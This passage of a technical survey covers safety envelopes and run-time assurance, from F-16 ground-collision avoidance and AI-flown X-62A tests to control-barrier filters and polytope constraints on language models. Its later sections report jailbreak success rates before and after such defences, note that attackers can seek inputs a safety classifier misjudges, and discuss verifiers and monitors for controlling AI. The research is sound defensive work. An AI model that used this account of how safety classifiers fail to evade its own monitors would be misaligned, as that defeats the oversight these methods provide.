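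*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a similar simulated taxiing task, replacing the network's single position estimate with a set of possible positions. Engineers use images with known positions to make the sets large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. A monitor can then require an action that is safe for every position in the set.

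Conformal prediction works with any network, but its guarantee holds only if new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images. A network calibrated on morning images has no guarantee on afternoon images. The 95 percent guarantee also applies to each image rather than to a whole journey. Over 30 independent images, the chance that every prediction set contains the true position is 21 percent.

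### The X-62A

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop trustworthy autonomy for air combat. In August 2020, an agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated contest, according to DARPA (2023). The programme then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School had long used to test different flight controls.

The agents learned by flying billions of simulated manoeuvres and receiving rewards for good ones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, programme manager Ryan Hefron says the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would break a real aircraft. The team added the structural limits before the live dogfights.

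#### The written limits

The Air Current reports that the aircraft also has its own system of "safety trips", which monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learned agents. The pilots on board can also disengage the agent.

The flights also followed training rules. *Autonomy for the World*, a page by Shield AI, one of the agents' developers, mentions "knock-it-off" criteria for ending an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. This limit is easy to check, but it is not the boundary of a safe set. In a dive like the one over Arizona in 2016, an aircraft at 10,100 feet would break the limit a tenth of a second later whatever its controller did.

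The limit works because it leaves enough height for recovery. The earlier estimate was that an aircraft loses about 1,435 m while recovering from that dive. If it began its recovery at 10,000 feet above sea level, it would clear the desert around Edwards Air Force Base, which is at an elevation of about 700 m, by roughly 900 m.

Keeping clear of the opponent is harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-62A often came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of a human-flown F-16, and that the tests included head-to-head engagements. At 240 m/s and 9 g, an aircraft's turning radius is about 660 m. By the mirror argument for two aircraft, it would need at least 1,300 m to be sure of escaping an opponent who flew straight at it, trying to collide. No limit on the X-62A alone could therefore guarantee separation in a head-on pass at 610 m. The tests also relied on the human pilot to avoid a collision,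 much as RSS relies on the car ahead not to brake harder than assumed.

#### Flights and violations

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flight tests with agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, split between DARPA's programme and one of AFRL's own. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a total of 21 missions before the first dogfights against human pilots in autumn 2023. Hefron said the pilots on board never had to take control from the agents during these missions. He declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified.

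Little information about violations is public. Breaking Defense (2024) cites a claim in a DARPA video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Shield AI describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority. The two statements may refer to different rules, and neither gives a violation rate, which would require a list of the rules, the number of breaches and the hours flown.

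Twenty-one missions without a takeover are also weak evidence that takeovers are rare. If pilots needed to take over in 13 percent of missions, about one in twenty sets of 21 missions would have no takeovers. The crews switched between agents, so the missions were not identical trials.

As with TaxiNet, the limits can protect the aircraft without showing that the agent performs well within them. Testing is also needed to find out whether skills learned in simulation carry over to flight. According to Aerospace America, the Test Pilot School tested this in 2025 in a project called Have Remy, in which agents trained to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then flew the X-62A.

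#### From simulated targets to live sensors

In April 2026, the X-62A flew 27 practice intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful and describes them as a move from simulated target data to live infrared sensor data.

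With this change, part of TaxiNet's problem also arises in flight. The aircraft can still use its own instruments to check limits on its altitude and structural load. But checking a minimum distance from the target requires the target's accurate position, and an agent that relies on the infrared sensor may act on a wrong one.

In a parallel project that month, the school tested stricter safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. Taylor's (2026) *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that the kit leaves the fighter's core software unchanged. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control.

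## Why these envelopes had few variables and won agreement

The limits on the X-62A and on TaxiNet's aircraft refer to quantities such as altitude, structural load and distance from a centreline, and do not refer to the neural network. The earlier envelopes also use few variables. In six of the seven below, only three or four variables determine whether a state is safe.

| Case | Failure set | Variables | Source of the dynamics | Backup action | Who set the parameters | Left out |
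|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground avoidance | hitting terrain with the landing gear up | about 4, plus a terrain profile | the F-16's flight characteristics | roll level and pull up at 5 g | designers, after tests with pilots | landing, refuelling, slow flight |
| Simplex pendulum | rod falls or cart runs out of track | 4 | mechanics, in a linear model | simple balancing controller | engineers, from the limits of the equipment | large leans, damaged motors |
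| Two-aircraft game | less than 5 nautical miles apart | 3 | level flight at constant speed | turn at the maximum rate | FAA for the distance, researchers for the turn rates | climbs, changes of speed |
| ACAS X check | within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | 7 in the advisory table | straight flight with a vertical acceleration | climb or descend, more steeply if necessary | researchers, who varied the pilot's delay | intruders that manoeuvre |
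| Cruise control | headway under 1.8 s | 3 | speed and acceleration | brake | researchers, from a rule of thumb for drivers | sudden braking ahead |
| RSS following distance | a crash the rear car helped cause | 3 | speed and acceleration | brake at a stated rate or harder | left to regulators | errors of perception |
| TaxiNet monitors | leaving the pavement | 3 | rolling and braking | slow down or stop | research teams | the content of camera images |

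The F-16's variable count is approximate because its computer simulates the recovery instead of evaluating a formula. Height above the terrain, speed, dive angle and bank angle largely determine the result.

### Five conditions

Engineers could build these envelopes because five conditions held, at least roughly. Where one of them failed, the envelope usually caused trouble.

#### The failure is a region in a few measurable variables

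In the formation-flying example from Hobbs and colleagues, the state of the two aircraft has eight variables, four for position and four for velocity. The failure set depends only on the distance between them, which must not fall below 30 m. One line of code can check this, however complicated the aircraft are.

The Cessna fails this condition, because height alone cannot distinguish a landing from a crash. RSS has a related difficulty, because whether a car helped cause a crash depends on what it did beforehand. RSS's designers kept the list of variables short by defining proper conduct in terms of gaps, speeds and accelerations.

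#### Engineers know the dynamics within error bounds

A model can be inaccurate as long as its designers know how large the error could be and allow for the worst case. Allowing for the worst case works when the brakes may be slightly weak, but when the road may be icy, it makes the following distance too long for normal traffic.

Human behavior is harder to bound than a vehicle's physical performance. The two-aircraft game allows the other pilot any turn the aircraft is physically capable of, whereas RSS assumes that the driver ahead will brake no harder than an agreed limit. Both assumptions support a valid proof, but a driver can exceed the agreed limit just by braking harder.

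#### Sensors report the state in time

Delays and measurement errors use up part of the margin. Suppose a car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, its sensors measure position to within 1 m, and its computer takes 0.1 s to react. The car travels 2 m during that delay, so it must start braking 25 + 1 + 2 = 28 m from the wall. The F-16 in the Arizona dive lost about 27 m of height every tenth of a second.

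A bad sensor can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a faulty inertial navigation system must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore acts only when its supporting systems are working. TaxiNet's camera did not reliably meet this condition either.

#### A backup action leads to a state that stays safe

A car can stop as a backup, but some vehicles have no backup that simple. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues of revising an aviation standard, describes a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft. If the aircraft crosses the boundary of its permitted area, the safety system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. Coming down early is acceptable because the route runs over unpopulated land, so the backup is safe only with a rule about where the aircraft may fly.

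The F-16's pull-up meets this condition only temporarily. It leaves the aircraft clear of nearby terrain, but if the pilot is still unconscious, the aircraft may dive again. Auto GCAS can repeat the recovery, but it cannot land the aircraft, so someone must eventually take over.

#### The people affected agree on the loss and on false alarms

Nobody needed persuading that an F-16 flying into a mountain is a loss. How early the system should act was a separate question, and agreement on the loss does not answer it. Suppose a crash will follow with probability p unless the system intervenes. If a crash costs L and an unneeded intervention costs c, intervening is better on average when

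pL > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(L + c).

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act once p exceeds 0.1 percent. A squadron that trains at very low altitude may consider a false alarm 50 times as bad as this assumes. It would then want the system to wait until p reaches about 4.8 percent, even though it values the aircraft and pilot just as highly.

The Auto GCAS designers settled this question with pilots' help. In the 1995 study behind the 1.5-second criterion, pilots rated each recovery's timing and aggressiveness, as well as their own anxiety. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the finished system lets the pilot choose between two settings. "Norm" has buffers suited to most flying, while "min" shrinks them for low-level flight and gives less protection. Pilots can also switch the system off, and this option increased their trust in it.

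One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Suppose an early trigger prevents 98 percent of crashes while the system is on, but 10 percent of pilots switch the system off. It then prevents about 88 percent of crashes overall. If a later trigger prevents only 95 percent while the system is on, but 99 percent of pilots leave the system on, it prevents about 94 percent overall.

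Lifts have the opposite priorities. Hobbs and colleagues note that a lift door must almost never fail to detect a person in its way, while false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs.

Margins differed in the other cases too. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft five nautical miles apart, about 60 times the horizontal distance in the ACAS X check. Researchers used three different limits for TaxiNet's aircraft, and the braking values in RSS are still not settled. RSS also needed an argument about which crashes to count as losses.

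### What physics supplied and what designers supplied

Inertia makes short predictions reliable. A car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² will be at most 4 cm behind where it would have coasted after a tenth of a second. Limits on control forces matter just as much, because they apply to opponents too. If another aircraft could turn instantly, no state near it would be safe, and the reachable set would cover most of the sky.

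Symmetry removes variables, as it did in the two-aircraft game. In the formation-flying example, it reduces the eight numbers to four, for relative position and relative velocity. If the aircraft could accelerate equally in every direction, compass direction would not matter either, and three numbers would remain: the distance, the closing speed and the sideways speed. Real aircraft cannot do this, so the two-aircraft game has to keep heading as a variable.

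Designers achieved the rest of the simplification by narrowing the task. Auto GCAS has one recovery manoeuvre, although an F-16 can escape from the ground in many ways. The corresponding system for avoiding other aircraft has nine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS also must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its angle of attack is too high. The two-aircraft game similarly fixes both speeds and rules out climbing.

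Some of this narrowing also helped win agreement. Pilots learn the wings-level pull-up in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that its familiarity contributed to pilots' strongly positive view of the system. An optimal escape might save more height, but pilots would find it harder to predict. It would also need more computing power than some older aircraft have.

Engineers can use models with many variables if they supply a backup manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents a filter for the X-62A that needs a model of the aircraft, a function describing the limit, and a backup such as returning to level flight. The onboard computer simulates the backup and mixes its commands with the pilot's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe set. This avoids the Hamilton–Jacobi grid and the computationally intensive derivatives that some barrier-function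 filters need.

The developers tested the filter in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-load, altitude and position. It kept the aircraft within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that engineers can use an envelope even when the model is large, provided the limits are simple. Each of these limits involved only one or two quantities, such as altitude or distance from a fence.

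### How ASTM F3269 records agreement

ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes F3269, a standard on run-time assurance. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only how an unmanned aircraft flies. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also applies to other aircraft systems, and ASTM suggests that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft.

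The standard calls the unverified part of the system the complex function. In its ground-collision example, this is the pilot, who is licensed but may become disoriented or pass out. Cofer gave a neural network this role when adapting the 2017 edition for learned components. The designer must surround the complex function with a safety monitor, a recovery function, a switch between the complex and recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed.

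Designers must also set two limits. The recovery function takes over when the aircraft crosses the inner limit, called the trigger threshold. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, called the predefined bounds, the run-time assurance system has failed. For the car, the outer limit could be the wall, and the inner limit could be the 28 m distance at which it must start braking.

The standard then defines where the system can protect the aircraft at all. If D_RF is the set of operating conditions in which at least one recovery function works, and D_M the set in which at least one monitor works, the coverage is

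D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is meant to fly at 10 to 40 m/s, but engineers have shown that its monitor works only up to 35 m/s and its recovery function only from 15 m/s, so the two together cover 15 to 35 m/s. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the designer must either fill the gaps with new monitors and recovery functions or forbid operation there. An F-16, by contrast, is allowed to fly too slowly for Auto GCAS, because its pilot may fly without the system.

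F3269 leaves the trigger threshold and the false alarm rate to the designer. It requires ("shall") the designer to define both limits and quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It recommends ("should") that the designer choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and write that rate into the system's specification. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the applicant decides the size of the safety margins, and that the working group left its diagram of the margins out because it was beyond the standard's scope.

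F3269 therefore reflects agreement on the parts of a safety system and the decisions its designers must document, but not on specific margins. The IEEE standard for road vehicles similarly names limits without giving their values. Leaving the margins open makes F3269 useful for many kinds of aircraft, but it also lets two manufacturers comply with very different margins, and the certification authority has to judge whether each is acceptable.

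The agreement was also among a particular group of people. The contributors Nagarajan and colleagues name come from manufacturers, aviation consultancies, research institutes, the US Air Force's laboratory and the FAA. None represents passengers or people living under flight paths, who may weigh false alarms and crashes differently.

### When run-time assurance is a poor choice

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance in three situations:

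- A simple controller can do the job.
- Engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, or ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence in it.
- A failure would endanger neither people nor the mission.

This is because the safety system makes the vehicle more expensive and more complicated, adds parts that can fail, and may require more evidence for certification. It also gives attackers another way in.

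Whether run-time assurance reduces crashes can depend on how safe the controller already is. As a rough example, suppose a complex controller alone would cause 1,000 crashes per million flight hours. Run-time assurance prevents 98 percent of them, but its unneeded recoveries cause one crash per million hours, so the total falls to 21. If a simple, verified controller alone would cause only 0.1 crashes per million hours, adding the same system raises the total to about 1, roughly ten times as many as before.

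ASTM adds that designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. If the controller keeps crossing the threshold, the recovery function flies the aircraft for much of the flight. The aircraft may stay safe, but it will not do its job, and it will depend on the recovery function far more often than its designers intended.

### Whether the envelopes look simple only in hindsight

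These envelopes may seem simple only because decades of accidents and flight tests showed engineers what to include. The history of Auto GCAS supports this. It entered service about thirty years after its first flights, and in that time engineers replaced the radar altimeter with a terrain map and measured when pilots wanted a recovery to start. Its exceptions for refuelling and slow flight cannot be derived from the equation for a pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

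Experience mainly changed the sensors, exceptions and margins of each envelope, and had much less influence on its core. A car's stopping distance follows from elementary mechanics, and the three variables of the two-aircraft game follow from symmetry. Auto GCAS had to prevent the same failure, hitting the ground, in the 1980s and in 2014.

Engineers also found some mistakes without waiting for an accident. Analysis exposed the missing case in the RSS formula, and proofs and simulations exposed unsafe ACAS X advice. These checks worked because the specifications were precise enough to be shown wrong.

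A more serious problem is that the five conditions come mostly from projects that succeeded. Engineers who never found a short list of variables probably published no envelope, so we cannot tell from these cases how often the search fails. Success can also depend on small details, such as whether an aircraft's landing gear retracts.

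## Safe sets for language models

Since 2024, researchers have tried to build safe sets for language models. Unlike a vehicle's stopping distance, the harm a text can do has no known formula, so most of them use a classifier instead. This is a program that learns from labelled examples to score a text or a model's internal state. The researchers count a negative score as failure and then apply much the same mathematics as for a vehicle. Any guarantee therefore applies to the score, and it covers the harm itself only to the extent that the classifier is right.

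### A conversation as a control problem

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that engineers cannot judge an AI system's output in isolation, because the harm depends on what the user does next. In their example, a chatbot helping a child prepare food recommends putting a bowl in the microwave. The advice contains no harmful words, but it can start a fire if the child picks a metal bowl. A filter that predicted this would change the advice to "a microwave-safe bowl".

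They distinguish human values, which an AI system should promote as well as it can, from human needs, such as not being injured or ruined, which it must never violate. The state consists of the outside world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal representation of the conversation. Both the system's output and the user's actions change it. As in the two-aircraft game, the system plays against an opponent, an imagined user who behaves as badly as the designers' assumptions allow. If the user might do anything, almost no advice is safe, so designers may assume that the user won't do certain things, such as knowingly take a harmful action.

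A chatbot often cannot observe whether it has hurt someone, so Bajcsy and Fisac define two failure sets. The true set contains the states that violate a critical need. The inferred set contains the internal states in which the AI system assesses that a failure may have occurred. Their theorem shows that the system never enters the inferred set if the monitor accepts the starting state and correctly predicts whether the backup policy will work, and if the user's behavior stays within the assumptions. The system may still enter the true set if its assessment misses a kind of harm.

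The inferred set could come from designers' rules, users' feedback, a user's behaviour, or the common sense that a language model picks up in training. To illustrate the last source, Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to microwave popcorn in a bowl. GPT-4 listed an unsuitable bowl among the possible dangers. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal and expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

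### A barrier function for the next word

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) presents a simpler filter that considers only the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the program picks one at random according to these probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue treat the text so far as the state x and the next token t as the control input. The dynamics are exact, unlike a model of a car's brakes, because the new state x⊕t is just x with t added to the end.

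The goal in their experiments was positive text. They used RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to rate text as positive, neutral or negative, and defined

h(x) = positive score − the larger of the neutral and negative scores.

The failure set is all text with h(x) < 0. The filter permits a token only if

h(x⊕t) ≥ γh(x),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. At γ = 0 the filter is an ordinary blocklist, which stops only tokens that would make the score negative. At γ = 1 the score may never fall.

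Suppose the text so far is "Thank you, the soup was", its score is 0.5, and γ is 0.8. The next token must then keep the score at 0.4 or more. With invented probabilities and scores for four candidates, the filter works as follows:

| Next word | Original probability | Score with this word | Decision | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 30% | 0.70 | allowed | 60% |
| warm | 20% | 0.45 | allowed | 40% |
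| late | 30% | 0.10 | blocked | 0 |
| cold | 20% | −0.40 | blocked | 0 |

The barrier filter blocks "late" because the score would fall too fast, whereas a blocklist would allow it because the score would still be positive. The filter then scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 100 percent, which is the smallest change to the model's probabilities that satisfies the rule. Even if every later token lowers the score as far as the rule permits, the score will still be about 0.05 (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) after ten tokens.

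The filter has no separate backup controller. If it blocks a likely token, it tries less likely ones. It could also end the text, which would leave the score unchanged, but Miyaoka and Inoue consider this too strong an intervention.

They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with 100 short continuations of one opening sentence. The blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for the barrier filter at γ = 0.2 and 162 at γ = 0.7. Staying away from the boundary apparently left the barrier filter with fewer tokens to reject. The advantage was less clear in Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, which used 50 openings from Reddit. There the blocklist rejected 368 tokens per text, and the barrier filter rejected between 299 and 575 for γ from 0.2 to 0.8.

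RoBERTa learned to rate complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones, so it might block "You are clumsy" even if the sentence would have ended in a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tested a version that generates three tokens before checking the score. They compared it with a method that generates several continuations and favours the best. With only two continuations, that method produced non-positive text 30 percent of the time, while the filter, which keeps generating until it has enough acceptable continuations, never did.

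### Boundaries inside the model

While it processes a text, a language model represents it internally as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In Llama 2 7B the list has 4,096 entries. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, drew their boundary there, in the form of a polytope, a region with flat faces. Each face, or facet, is a linear constraint

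φₖᵀf ≤ ξₖ,

where f is a list of features computed from the hidden state. A program learns the weights φₖ and thresholds ξₖ from texts labelled safe or unsafe. The labels can come from human annotators or from records of whether an attack on the model succeeded.

When the hidden state leaves the polytope during generation, the method applies the smallest change that moves it back inside, and the model continues from there. This change to the hidden state is the control input. For example, suppose there are only two features, with the constraints f₁ ≤ 0.5 and f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1. The point (0.7, 0.2) violates the first constraint, so the method would move it to (0.5, 0.2).

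Chen and colleagues tested three models against nine kinds of attack designed to make a model produce harmful text. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples of the three most effective kinds. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 percent on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent on Qwen2-1.5B. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed.

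Refusing every request the polytope flagged worked much less well on Ministral. Its MMLU score dropped from 63.4 to 28.5 percent, presumably because the polytope flagged many harmless questions. Steering with an ordinary neural-network classifier gave a weaker defence, even though the classifier was more accurate than the polytope on Llama 2 (97 percent against 91). A classifier can therefore label existing examples accurately but still be poorly suited to choosing how to move the hidden state.

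Ministral often produced incoherent text when the method steered it under attack. Gibberish counts as a failed attack, so part of the improvement on this model may reflect broken output instead of safe answers. Chen and colleagues also say they lack a rigorous theory of the method. The known results on learning polytopes depend on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice.

The facets are easier to interpret than most neural networks. Although the training labels did not include categories of harm, one facet responded mainly to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examined whether flat facets are the best shape. Its learned boundaries converged to two planes, which suggests that a simple shape may be enough to reproduce the labels.

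A polytope of this kind is a constraint set because it marks which hidden states count as unsafe now but does not predict where the text is heading. *BarrierSteer* (2026) adds a barrier condition. It treats text generation as motion through hidden-state space, uses learned classifiers as barrier functions, and corrects the hidden state to keep it in the safe region.

*RBCBF* also lets the program go back to an earlier point in the text and continue differently. It treats a violation as the result of risk built up over many tokens. Unlike a vehicle, a language model can undo its recent output, but only until someone has read it or another program has acted on it.

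### Learning what a spill looks like

The same specification problem arises with robots. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A spill is easy to recognise in a photograph but very hard to define by the positions and speeds of the sweets. In some states, a spill is also unavoidable even though nothing has fallen out yet, for instance just after the arm has yanked up the bottom of the bag.

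Their method first trains a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers z and predicts how z changes when the robot acts. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled safe or failed, is negative where it detects a failure. The safe set then follows from

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. V(z) is the lowest score that will occur from now on if the robot does its best. If it is negative, the robot can no longer prevent the failure. This is the value function of the two-aircraft game without the opponent. In one experiment z had 544 entries, far too many for a grid, so a second neural network learned an approximation of V by trial and error inside the world model.

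Nakamura and colleagues report that their safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. The filter also reduced failures by 63.6 percent compared with a robot controller trained by imitation. They checked the method on a simulated vehicle avoiding a round obstacle because they could compute the true safe set there on a grid. The labels in that test came from the vehicle's exact position, so they were correct by construction. The test could therefore reveal errors in the learned value function, but not the effects of people mislabeling images. The researchers say that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

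### Recovery instead of refusal

A chatbot that detects a dangerous request can usually refuse it, but refusing to steer a car approaching an obstacle causes the crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces an AI agent's dangerous action with a safer one. They contrast ReGuard with methods that judge the text itself, including *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), which had already applied reachability to language models.

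ReGuard defines failure by outcomes. In one of its tasks, an agent must get a shopping cart under a budget of 50 dollars before checkout and can remove only a few items. This safe set has a simple formula. With r removals left, the agent can still succeed if

cart total − the r most expensive items ≤ 50.

Suppose the cart contains items at 40, 35, 20 and 10 dollars, and the agent may remove two. Removing the two most expensive would leave 30 dollars, so the state is safe. If the agent first removes the 10-dollar item, the lowest total it can still reach is 95 − 40 = 55 dollars. It can then no longer meet the budget, even though it has not reached checkout yet.

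ReGuard, a small language model based on Llama 3.2 1B, had to learn this from the text of the web page. It was trained in a simulator to predict the worst future margin and to choose actions that improve it. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while Llama models without this training succeeded from four or five. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without this training, but eight carts are too few to rank it against ReGuard.

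The driving task was a harder test. The agent receives a text description of a car's position and the obstacles around it, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each model chose every steering action itself.

| Model | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
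| Llama trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other agents. They compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, and its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected agents. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because a monitor that looks one step ahead often intervenes too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents, which is evidence that predicting unavoidable failures matters for language-model agents as well as for vehicles.

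In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. A controller with exact knowledge supplied the correct action in both cases, so this task tested only how well ReGuard phrased the advice.

The five designs assign the parts of a control problem as follows:

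| Work | State | Dynamics | Control input | Failure set | Backup action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and Fisac | the world, the user's mind and the AI system's internal state | effects of the system's and the user's actions | the system's output | violated needs, as the system infers them | policy that only avoids failure |
| Miyaoka and Inoue | text so far | adding a token | next token | negative sentiment score | none, except trying other tokens |
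| Chen and colleagues | hidden state | the language model's own computation | change to the hidden state | everything outside the polytope | moving back inside |
| Nakamura and colleagues | compressed camera images | learned world model | robot's movement | images classified as failures | learned safety policy |
| Pandya and colleagues | text describing the situation | simulator during training | agent's action, written as text | crashing, leaving the road or exceeding the budget | learned recovery policy |

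### What is proved about the harm

Let S be the set of states where the learned score h is zero or positive, and let D be the set of states that are actually harmful. A barrier argument can show that the system never leaves S. To conclude that no harm occurs, engineers also need to show that S and D do not overlap. The barrier argument only assumes this property of the classifier.

Some of the strongest mathematical results depend little on what the score means. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* models a language model in continuous time and proves that controlling only the first token turns any function that meets mild assumptions into a control barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for toxicity classifiers that holds for almost every choice of the language model's weights. For vehicles, finding a valid barrier function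 was the main difficulty, because limited braking and engine power rule out most candidates. If almost any function qualifies for a language model, validity does not show that engineers have chosen the right one, since even a classifier trained on the wrong labels could qualify.

A safety margin helps if the score is only slightly wrong. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier filters let text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. They prove that, under stated conditions, their filter keeps text a chosen distance from the threshold, and they calculate how large a disturbance it can tolerate. But a margin of 0.1 would not stop a harmful text that the classifier scores at 0.6 instead of −0.3, because the error is nine times the margin.

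Miyaoka and Inoue's experiments show that the score and the intended quality can differ. In 2024 they reported that all the filtered texts were positive, but one of their blocklist examples contains the words "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." In 2025 they had a separate language model rate how positive the texts were. The average rating was 0.24 without a filter and between 0.35 and 0.39 for values of γ from 0 to 0.8. At γ = 1 it reached 0.66, but the filter rejected about 10,500 tokens per text, and their sample output degenerated into a string of cheerful hashtags. The second model's ratings may be wrong too, but they suggest that keeping h positive improved the texts only moderately.

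The classifier's error rate determines how much harm remains. Suppose 5 percent of the texts a model would write are harmful, and the classifier accepts 10 percent of the harmful texts and 95 percent of the harmless ones. After the filter discards the rest, about 0.55 percent of the remaining texts are harmful, or 5,500 in every million. That is about one-ninth of the original share, but all 5,500 lie inside the safe set. Real error rates can be higher. On a large collection of sentences labelled by category of harm, Chen and colleagues' polytope for Ministral reached an average accuracy of 82.5 percent with 40 facets.

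Such a rate also applies only to texts like those in the test. Attackers look for inputs that the classifier misjudges, so its errors may be much more frequent under attack than on average. This is the same perception gap that arises with images. TaxiNet's engineers could measure the aircraft's true distance from the centreline and compare it with the network's estimate. But for toxicity or psychological harm, the reference is usually another set of human labels, and people may disagree about those.

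Pandya and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they use outcomes that can be measured directly, such as a crash in a simulator or the total of a shopping bill. The learned prediction remains uncertain. In the driving tests, ReGuard's monitor recognised as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions after which its own recovery policy could not have prevented a failure, so the set it treats as safe includes states from which the car will crash. The researchers also acknowledge that the method needs simulators that report safety outcomes reliably, which many tasks for AI agents still lack.

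## Whether AI harms can be given an envelope

Some researchers want AI systems to have the kind of guarantee that a vehicle has inside its envelope. A guarantee based on a learned safety score covers only the score, so these researchers would instead describe mathematically how a system affects the world, state which effects are unacceptable, and prove that those effects are impossible or very unlikely. Critics reply that nobody can describe the most serious harms precisely enough for such a proof to mean much. The strength of this objection depends on the harm, since an overheating boiler is much easier to specify than a misleading conversation.

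### Guaranteed safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One proof checker is only 300 lines of code. People can therefore demand a proof from an AI system they don't trust, because a false proof fails the check however clever the system is.

They want secure hardware to make this check before any dangerous action. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. Another of their examples is a plane that cannot be flown into buildings. Its safety system would be close to Auto GCAS with buildings added to the terrain map and the pilot's override removed.

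Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is more capable than people. They reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find that way. But their argument applies only to a property that someone has already written in mathematical form.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The AI system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. The paper also recommends a run-time monitor and a backup system, so the framework closely resembles run-time assurance.

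| Guaranteed safe AI | Vehicle envelope | Car approaching a wall |
|---|---|---|
| World model | dynamics and control limits | position, speed and weakest braking rate |
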